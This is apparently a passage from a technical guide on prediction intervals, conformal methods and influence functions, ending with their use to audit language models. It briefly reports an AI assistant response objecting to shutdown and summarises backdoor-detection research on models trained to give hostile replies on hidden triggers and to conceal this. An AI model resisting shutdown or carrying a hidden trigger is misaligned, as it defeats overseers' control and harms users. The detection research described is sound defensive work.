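| 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |

The jackknife interval is 2 to 18, and the jackknife+ interval is 0 to 20. Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ has coverage of at least 1 − 2α, and they construct examples where coverage is close to that minimum. The plain jackknife has no coverage guarantee, and its coverage is zero for a contrived algorithm that always predicts worse after training on n cases than on n − 1. In practice both methods usually have coverage close to 1 − α, but the jackknife's can be much lower if removing one case changes the predictions a lot, as in least squares with nearly as many features as cases.

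### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction adds the new case to the training data with a guessed label and retrains the model. It keeps the guess unless the new case's residual is unusually large among all n + 1 residuals. In group B, a guess of 19 moves the mean to 11.8. The new case's residual is then 7.2, smaller than the 7.8 for the case labeled 4, so 19 is kept. With a guess of 21, the new case's residual is 8.8 and the other is 8.2, so 21 is excluded. The interval is 0 to 20, the same as for the jackknife+, but full conformal prediction guarantees 80% coverage, compared with 60% for the jackknife+.

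| Method | Training runs | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 1 − α |
| Jackknife | n + 1 | None |
| Jackknife+ | n | 1 − 2α |
| CV+ (omits one of K parts at a time) | K | 1 − 2α − √(2/n) |
| Full conformal | One per new case and guessed label | 1 − α |

### The discriminative jackknife

*Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) uses the jackknife+ formula but estimates the n leave-one-out models with influence functions. Its interval combines a fixed set of errors on the omitted cases with the changes in the new prediction, which vary from one new case to another. RUE uses only the changes, so the interval at the start of this section was too narrow.

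Higher-order influence functions, the further terms of the Taylor series in the case's weight, correct for the lost curvature that ordinary influence ignores. For group B:

| Order | Estimated effect of removing the 16 | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 to 19 |
| 2 | −1.875 | 0.25 to 19.75 |
| 3 | −1.97 | 0.06 to 19.94 |
| Exact refit | −2 | 0 to 20 |

Each order multiplies the remaining error by the case's leverage, which is 1/4 here. In group C with a small penalty, the leverage is 0.91, so two orders recover only 17% of the true change.

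The algorithm printed in the paper subtracts every term of the series, but the signs should alternate, as they do in the paper's appendix. The printed version would give a second-order estimate of −1.125 for the 16, which is worse than the first-order estimate.

On a simulated curve with few training cases at the extremes, second-order intervals widened where data were sparse, while first-order intervals had the same width everywhere. First-order influence can't produce constant widths in general, because it also depends on the new prediction's gradient.

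Alaa and van der Schaar then audited small networks on four regression data sets, with a coverage target of 90%. They tested whether wide intervals picked out the tenth of predictions with the largest errors. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.1 for a random ranking. The table gives coverage, followed by this area:

| Method | Yacht | Housing | Energy | Robot arm |
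|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative jackknife | 96%, 0.87 | 99.8%, 0.80 | 98%, 0.77 | 94%, 0.88 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100%, 0.67 | 99.6%, 0.86 | 100%, 0.84 | 100%, 0.83 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 70%, 0.66 | 5%, 0.85 | 10%, 0.84 | 90%, 0.82 |
| Deep ensembles | 0%, 0.87 | 19%, 0.62 | 24%, 0.80 | 22%, 0.82 |
| Bayesian network | 82%, 0.81 | 89%, 0.88 | – | 100%, 0.89 |

Only the discriminative jackknife and Monte Carlo dropout reached the target on all four sets. Both often exceeded it by a wide margin, which suggests their intervals were wider than necessary, but the paper does not report the widths. The ensembles did badly partly because their intervals reflected disagreement between networks but not noise. The appendix also gives the half-width as 1.645 times the variance, when it should be 1.645 times the standard deviation. The rankings are hard to compare because each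 method had to find the errors in its own predictions. On the yacht data, the mean squared error was 27 for the discriminative jackknife's network and 328 for the ensemble.

### Full conformal prediction with one training run

Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, estimate the effect of adding the new case. They treat the network as linear around its trained parameters and use the Gauss-Newton matrix as H̃. If y is the guessed label and h = ∇f(x) · H̃⁻¹∇f(x), which is the Laplace variance, then the residuals after retraining are about

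new case: (y − f(x))/(1 + h)

training case i: yᵢ − f(xᵢ) − sᵢ(y − f(x))/(1 + h),

where sᵢ is the similarity used in Ho and HeC3. Both are straight lines in y, so the auditor can calculate where their sizes cross instead of trying one label after another. The formulas are exact for a linear model with squared error. For the four-group example, with a penalty of 0.1 and a target of 90%, they give:

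| Group | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 to 17.5 | 15.5 |
| B | −0.5 to 19.2 | 19.7 |
| C | −10.0 to 21.0 | 31.0 |
| D | −68.7 to 68.7 | 137.4 |

The widths increase from A to D, an order that none of the curvature-based scores produced alone. But A's interval is almost as wide as B's, even though A's labels all lie within 1 of their mean. The method ranks the residuals of all groups together, so B's large residuals also widen A's interval, which average coverage allows.

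Tailor and colleagues tested the method on networks with 50 units per layer. For the main experiments they divided each residual by √(1 − leverage), which worked better than using plain residuals. The table shows average widths for a 90% target, with the actual coverage in brackets:

| Data set (cases) | Split conformal | Gauss-Newton | Gauss-Newton with a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht (308) | 2.55 (89.6%) | 1.59 (87.4%) | 1.99 (89.4%) |
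| Housing (506) | 10.6 (89.6%) | 9.2 (90.6%) | 13.1 (90.1%) |
| Energy (768) | 1.94 (89.4%) | 1.46 (88.3%) | 1.75 (90.5%) |
| Bike (10,886) | 131 (90.3%) | 99 (89.4%) | 128 (90.0%) |
| Protein (45,730) | 13.0 (89.8%) | 10.2 (87.5%) | 12.7 (89.8%) |
| Facebook (81,311) | 16.4 (90.0%) | 18.4 (90.5%) | 21.5 (90.1%) |

The Gauss-Newton intervals were narrower than the split conformal ones on five of the six datasets, but they clearly missed the target coverage on the protein data. Part of their advantage comes from split conformal prediction holding out half of the training data. When it held out only a quarter, its average interval width on the bike data fell from 131 to 114.

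In a smaller experiment with 100 new cases and 50 guessed labels, exact full conformal prediction required 5,000 training runs and took about 5,000 times as long as the approximation. Its intervals had an average width of 0.45, compared with 0.58 for the approximation and 0.62 for split conformal prediction. But its coverage was only 87%, against 91% for the other two, so part of the difference in width came from lower coverage. When the approximation used only the last layer's curvature, its coverage fell far below the target on three of the larger data sets.

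### When new cases come from a different population

If the hospital's new patients are older than those in the training data, the two groups are no longer exchangeable. *JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) adapts the jackknife+ to covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. It weights each training case by w(x), the ratio of its input's density in the new population to its density in the old one. The limits of the interval are then weighted quantiles.

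The new case also has a weight, but its error is unknown, so the method treats that error as infinite. With 99 training cases of weight 1 and a 90% target, a new case with a weight above 11 gets an infinite interval. This is sensible for an input that the training data hardly cover, but it doesn't help with a decision.

JAW, the version with exact refits, keeps the jackknife+ coverage guarantee of 1 − 2α if the weights are correct and the training population includes every kind of case in the new one. JAWA replaces the refits with influence functions of up to third order. Prinster and colleagues trained on 200 cases from each of five data sets and skewed the test cases themselves, so they knew the weights. JAW's coverage exceeded the 90% target on all five, for networks and random forests. JAWA, tested only on networks, came close to the target more consistently than unweighted influence-based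 intervals. An auditor would have to estimate the weights, but Prinster and colleagues report similar results with estimated weights.

They also start from an acceptable range of error and estimate the chance that a prediction falls within it. For example, a doctor may need to know the chance that a predicted radiation dose is within 10% of the best one, and a 90% interval wider than that doesn't give this probability. Their method finds the highest target coverage level at which the interval still fits inside the acceptable range. If that level is 92%, the estimated chance of an acceptable error is 92%, and the worst-case figure from the jackknife+ guarantee is 84%. Neither figure is guaranteed for an individual patient, because the coverage theorem concerns averages at a level fixed in advance, while this level depends on the data and the patient.

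### Which guarantees survive the approximation

The discriminative jackknife's guarantee of 1 − 2α coverage holds only in the limit of infinitely many orders of influence, and only if they all exist. The second-order version used in practice has no guarantee. JAWA's guarantee holds as either the order or the training set grows without limit. It also requires bounded higher derivatives and a loss that curves upward in every direction, which is usually not the case for deep networks.

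Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that their main method has no coverage guarantee, but the version that splits the data has one. It trains the network on one part of the data, then fits a linear model to the other part, using the network's gradients as fixed features. Full conformal prediction is exact for that linear model. Its intervals are wider than the main method's, as the table above shows.

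Another solution is to add a margin for the approximation error. *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS* (Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille, 2026) does this for kernel regression, a penalised method that predicts from similarities between inputs. The resulting interval contains the exact full conformal one, so it keeps the 1 − α coverage guarantee. Using influence functions makes the margin smaller. The proof depends on known limits on the smoothness of the loss and on the effect of the penalty, which are not available for an ordinary deep network.

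Even with exact refits, the guarantees average over training sets as well as new cases, but an auditor has only one trained model. *PRESCCO* (2026) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, coverage for a given training set can be arbitrarily low with both the jackknife+ and full conformal prediction, and another proof that stability restores a guarantee. A model is stable if removing one training case rarely changes a new prediction by much. Under a similar condition, *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) proves that slightly widened jackknife+ intervals reach the target coverage for a given training set in large samples.

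Influence functions estimate how much a new prediction changes when a training case is removed, so they can help an auditor judge whether stability is plausible. Barber and colleagues show that if removing a case changes the new prediction by more than ε with probability at most ν, then jackknife intervals widened by ε on each side have coverage of at least 1 − α − 2√ν. When ν = 0.0001 and the target is 90% (α = 0.1), coverage is at least 88%.

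### When to use split conformal prediction

If the auditor has labelled cases that the developer never used, split conformal prediction is the better choice. It gives up no training data, works for any model and needs only the model's predictions. With a 90% target, actual coverage will usually be between 88% and 92% if there are 1,000 such cases, and between about 84% and 95% if there are 100.

The auditor can still use the curvature to vary the width. Tailor and colleagues divide each held-out error by √(1 + h), find the quantile of the results, and multiply it by √(1 + h) for the new case. The coverage guarantee holds even if h is a poor measure of reliability, as long as the held-out cases aren't used to compute h. On the Facebook data, this reduced the average width of 99% intervals from 153 to 118. Dividing by the RUE score alone would give group D an interval of zero width.

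Influence-based intervals are more attractive when there are only a few hundred labelled cases and the developer trained on all of them, but the auditor then has no held-out cases for checking coverage. The auditor could check it by retraining ten times, each time without a different tenth of the data, but the same ten models are enough for CV+, which has a coverage guarantee. For a random forest, the auditor can get the leave-one-out predictions without retraining, by averaging only the trees that did not use the omitted case. An influence-based interval is therefore a reasonable choice for smooth models that the auditor can't retrain and for which no spare labels exist, but the auditor should report 90% as the target and not as guaranteed coverage.

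## Auditing a language model's answers

A language model generates its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), so the audit has to cover a sequence of predictions. Training also has several stages. Developers train the model on a large corpus of general text, then fine-tune it on example conversations, and often continue with human preferences or automatic rewards. Each stage has its own loss and starts from the previous stage's weights, so no single Hessian describes all of training. Developers also stop before the loss reaches a minimum, so influence estimates approximate the proximal Bregman response function better than they predict the effect of retraining.

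Few developers of widely used models publish their training text, so most studies use open models or models that the researchers trained themselves.

### Choosing what to differentiate

An influence function needs a single number to differentiate. The usual choice is the log-probability of the answer given the prompt, which is a sum over tokens:

f = log p(answer | prompt) = Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

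This shows which texts make the answer more likely, including texts that only taught the model the topic or the phrasing. To find out why the model preferred answer a to answer b, the auditor can differentiate a contrast instead:

f = log p(a | prompt) − log p(b | prompt).

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the auditor wants to know why it didn't name Sydney. Removing a travel guide to both cities would lower the log-probability of each answer by 0.05. Removing an encyclopedia entry on Canberra would lower the log-probability of "Canberra" by 0.04 and raise that of "Sydney" by 0.02. The guide has more influence on the log-probability of "Canberra", but removing it would not change the difference between the two log-probabilities, whereas removing the entry would reduce that difference by 0.06. The result depends on the alternative the auditor picks, since comparing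 "Canberra" with "Paris" would give the guide a large influence again.

In a long answer, most tokens have little to do with the claim the auditor doubts. Because the answer's log-probability is a sum over tokens, the auditor can keep only the terms for the tokens that state the claim.

Accuracy can't be the quantity, because its derivative is zero except where an answer flips from right to wrong. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied whether models prefer grammatical sentences to nearly identical ungrammatical ones, and used a smooth substitute:

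loss = −log σ(m), with m = log p(grammatical) − log p(ungrammatical),

where σ is the logistic function. The gradient of this loss is −σ(−m)∇m. A pair with m = 0 therefore gets a weight of 0.5, and a pair with m = 4 gets 0.02, so the audit mostly finds texts that support the model's weaker preferences.

### The first study of large models

Until 2023, the largest networks anyone had studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied them to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They approximated the curvature with EK-FAC, differentiated the log-probability of a response, and treated all parameters outside the fully connected layers as fixed.

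Computing the gradient of every training text would have taken as much computation as pretraining, so the researchers used two shortcuts. First, they selected 10,000 candidate texts per query with a variant of BM25, a keyword-search formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. This biases the results because it can't find texts that express the same idea in different words. Second, they compressed the query gradients so that many queries could share one pass over unfiltered text. They estimated that scanning about five million sequences of 512 tokens would usually find as many highly influential sequences as the keyword filter, and they scanned at least ten million. That was only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some of the most influential texts.

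The influence was spread over many texts. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a text would multiply the response's probability by e, or about 2.7. For the eight queries whose distributions were plotted, no text reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1, an increase of about 10%. But the influence was also very uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

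In larger models, the influential texts were related to the response more abstractly. In one response, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential texts shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", but were about unrelated subjects. For the largest, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer seems lonely and asks why its crew must leave. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, reports that the researchers also translated this exchange into Korean and Turkish. The English texts that most influenced the original also influenced the translations, and this effect was considerably stronger in larger models.

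A training text had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. If the prompt is a question about the first US president and the response is "George Washington", a text that names Washington before mentioning the office may have almost no influence, although a human reader would count it as support.

Grosse and colleagues checked their influence estimates against the proximal Bregman response function rather than against retraining. The responses they studied came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the estimates were for smaller models that had only been pretrained. The results therefore concern how pretraining made a response available to a model, and do not explain why the fine-tuned assistant gave that response instead of another.

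### Testing the rankings by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the top-ranked texts have the property that taught the model its answer. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, in the following steps:

1. Find every training sentence with a chosen property, such as a certain grammatical construction or both of the names that a fact connects.
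2. Train one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences.
3. Keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Rank five million or so training sentences by their influence on the contrast between the right and wrong versions of each item, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

They compared K-FAC with two other approximations. GradSim compares gradients without any curvature, and TrackStar uses the outer products of compressed gradients in place of the Hessian. The table gives the best result of the three:

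| Property | Example | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Same type | 26% |

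Among the influence methods, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. Curvature therefore seems worth computing. But keyword search with BM25 found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time and matched the best influence method on questions. It did worse on facts, partly because the test used the difference between its scores for the right and wrong statements. When the statements differ only in one name, this leaves just that name to search for. BM25 improved substantially when it searched for the right statement alone.

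An auditor often has no wrong version to contrast with the answer. Ranking by the correct version alone gave similar results to ranking by the contrast for facts, questions and "there" sentences, but the contrast was essential for reflexives and words that need a negative.

These models were small, and each was trained with a single random seed. Larger models may give different results, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

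This test counts a sentence without the chosen property as a miss, even though the model may have learned something relevant from it. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, may help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". To test such indirect evidence, Dai and colleagues trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained without them.

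Removing the indirect evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on sentence pairs not used for the ranking more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. This held for every phenomenon in all five models, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less. The effect was also specific, since removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

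This is good evidence that influence can find a body of text that a model's behaviour depends on. It is weaker evidence that influence can find the ten texts behind one answer, because Dai and colleagues averaged over hundreds of sentence pairs per phenomenon and removed tens of thousands of sentences. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others, and reports that redundant texts and distractors make attribution worse. Keyword search needs far less computation, so an auditor should run it too and read the top results from both methods.

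### Support and truth

Influence can show which texts make an answer more likely, but not whether those texts are right. If a thousand web pages repeat a mistake and ten correct it, the audit would find plenty of support for the mistaken answer. Another sample of web pages would contain the mistake in about the same proportion, so the answer would look reliable even with an accurate RUE score. The audit still helps, because a person can read the influential pages and check them against a better source.

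An answer can be correct even when an auditor finds no training document that states it. Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten most influential sentences for facts that their Wikipedia model had learned. Only 19% mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Removing the sentences that supported the tested facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model may have learned many correct answers from scattered associations, so an auditor should check other sources before calling an answer unsupported.

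### A reliability score without the Hessian

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, propose a score that requires no training data. Like the Laplace score, it is based on the first-order variance of a prediction, g · Σg, where g is the gradient of p, the probability that the model gives to its answer, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameters. The Laplace approximation sets Σ to the inverse Hessian. Grünefeld and colleagues instead assume that the parameters vary independently with the same variance σ², so Σ = σ²I and the variance of the prediction is σ²‖g‖². Since σ² is the same for every answer from one model, they drop it and use ‖g‖² as the epistemic score.

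For an answer of several tokens, the method averages the token probabilities, because the probability of the whole sequence shrinks exponentially with its length. The score is the squared length of the average gradient. For two tokens with gradients of length 1, the score is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite. The aleatoric score is the average of p(1 − p) over the tokens and requires no gradient.

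In the four-group example, each group's prediction is one parameter, so its gradient has length 1. Under the assumption, groups A, B, C and D therefore all get a score of 1, which does not depend on the number of similar training cases or how well the model fits them.

One reason Grünefeld and colleagues give for assuming equal variances is that an auditor without the training data would have to estimate the covariance from other text, which can mislead. They fine-tuned a small language model to classify newsgroup posts and compared several covariances with the one from the full data. Equal variances gave nearly the same ranking of test posts by uncertainty as the full data, with a rank correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for covariances estimated from a single subject area. A sample covering all the subject areas distorted each area's average uncertainty less than equal variances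 did, so representative training text is the better choice when an auditor has it.

Their second argument is that the loss of a large network is nearly flat in most directions, and that damping or the weight penalty gives all of these directions the same variance. But the few steep directions are the ones the data constrain, and they are what separates group A from group D. On small problems where sampling could estimate the true variance, the score's rank correlation with it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 in classification. On a non-linear regression problem it was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the Laplace score.

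They then tested how well the scores predict whether four language models answer questions correctly. TriviaQA asks for facts, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. The table shows the average AUROC:

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Spread of meanings over several sampled answers | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric | 0.60 | 0.60 |
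| Epistemic (gradient norm) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Epistemic and aleatoric combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of question. On TriviaQA, a model may be equally confident in right and wrong answers, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to correctness. On TruthfulQA, the popular answer conflicts with the true one, and they suggest that the model's parameters reflect this conflict. Asking the model to judge its own answers fails on TruthfulQA because the questions target beliefs the model picked up from its training text.

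The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two benchmarks. Most of the combined score's success on TruthfulQA comes from the aleatoric part, which reaches 0.60 using only the token probabilities, and the gradient adds 0.03. The method's main advantage is speed, as it was 46 to 107 times as fast as methods that sample further answers. Results varied a lot between models, and a classifier trained on the scores of three models did no better than chance on the fourth. Grünefeld and colleagues say that, because of this variation, the score can't be relied on for individual answers. They didn't test RUE or the Laplace score on language models, so the comparison doesn't show what the Hessian would have added.

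### Where a stated confidence comes from

Users can also ask a model how sure it is. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace the model's stated confidence to its training data. They asked open OLMo and Llama models questions from five data sets, then asked for the probability that each answer was correct. For each exchange, they used BM25 to search the pretraining data and the later training data separately, each time retrieving ten texts similar to the question and answer and ten similar to the confidence request and reply. They scored each text by the cosine similarity between its loss gradient and the gradient for the whole exchange.

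They compared every text about the content with every text about confidence, and divided the number of comparisons that the content texts won by the number that they lost. With both sources of data combined, the ratios were:

| Model | Ratio | Share won by content texts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 13 billion parameters | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 1.16 | 54% |

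Xia and colleagues conclude that the largest of these models may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified, but the evidence is weak. When they left the stated confidence out of the exchange, the ratios barely changed, at 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17. They take this to mean the method is robust, but it also suggests that the scores mostly reflect the question, the answer and the request. An auditor interested in the stated confidence should differentiate its log-probability alone, or the difference in log-probability between, say, "0.9" and "0.5".

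The method also considers only texts that share words with the exchange, uses gradients only with respect to the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) and ignores curvature. Xia and colleagues recommend the ratio for comparing models, not for judging individual replies.

### Flagging inputs and batches

Influence can also help detect inputs that make a model behave unusually. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a method that measures how closely the loss on a new input varies with the losses on trusted examples. To test it, they fine-tuned language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters to answer normally unless a hidden trigger appeared, and to give a fixed hostile reply when it did.

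With a simple trigger phrase, the influence-based method separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. Detectors that look for unusual internal activations also did well once the models had fully learned the trigger. With a trigger that depended on the user's occupation, the influence-based method reached 0.98, while the best other detector reached 0.76. On a model trained to hide the difference in its activations, the influence-based method reached 1.00 and the best other detector reached 0.91.

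The hostile reply was very different from a normal answer, which may have made detection easier. A trigger that produces a plausible but wrong answer would be a harder test. The method also takes more computation than checking activations, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm cases that a faster detector has flagged.

Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, look for prompts that lead a model to write insecure code. After the model responds to each prompt, they calculate ‖H̃⁻¹g‖, the size of the parameter change that training on the generated code would cause. Code unlike the model's normal training data should require a larger change. They use a one-sided t-test to compare the average for a batch of prompts with the average for a set of harmless ones. Because the training data are usually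 secret, they estimate the curvature, H̃, from 100 samples of public code.

The study tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 400 malicious and 400 harmless prompts written for the experiment. For prompts about authentication, the AUROC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.85 at the lowest share of malicious prompts and was close to 1 when 40% to 50% of the batch was malicious. For prompts about cloud infrastructure, the AUROC peaked between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the model. The false alarm rate on harmless batches stayed close to the chosen level, which ranged from 1% to 9%. Three tools that search code for known vulnerabilities gave inconsistent results across the models.

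A large parameter change shows that the code is unusual, but not that it is insecure. Longer programs may also produce larger changes because the loss is a sum over tokens. An auditor should therefore check whether the prompts in a flagged batch required more code. The test works on whole batches, and Quinzan and colleagues leave finding individual malicious prompts to future work.
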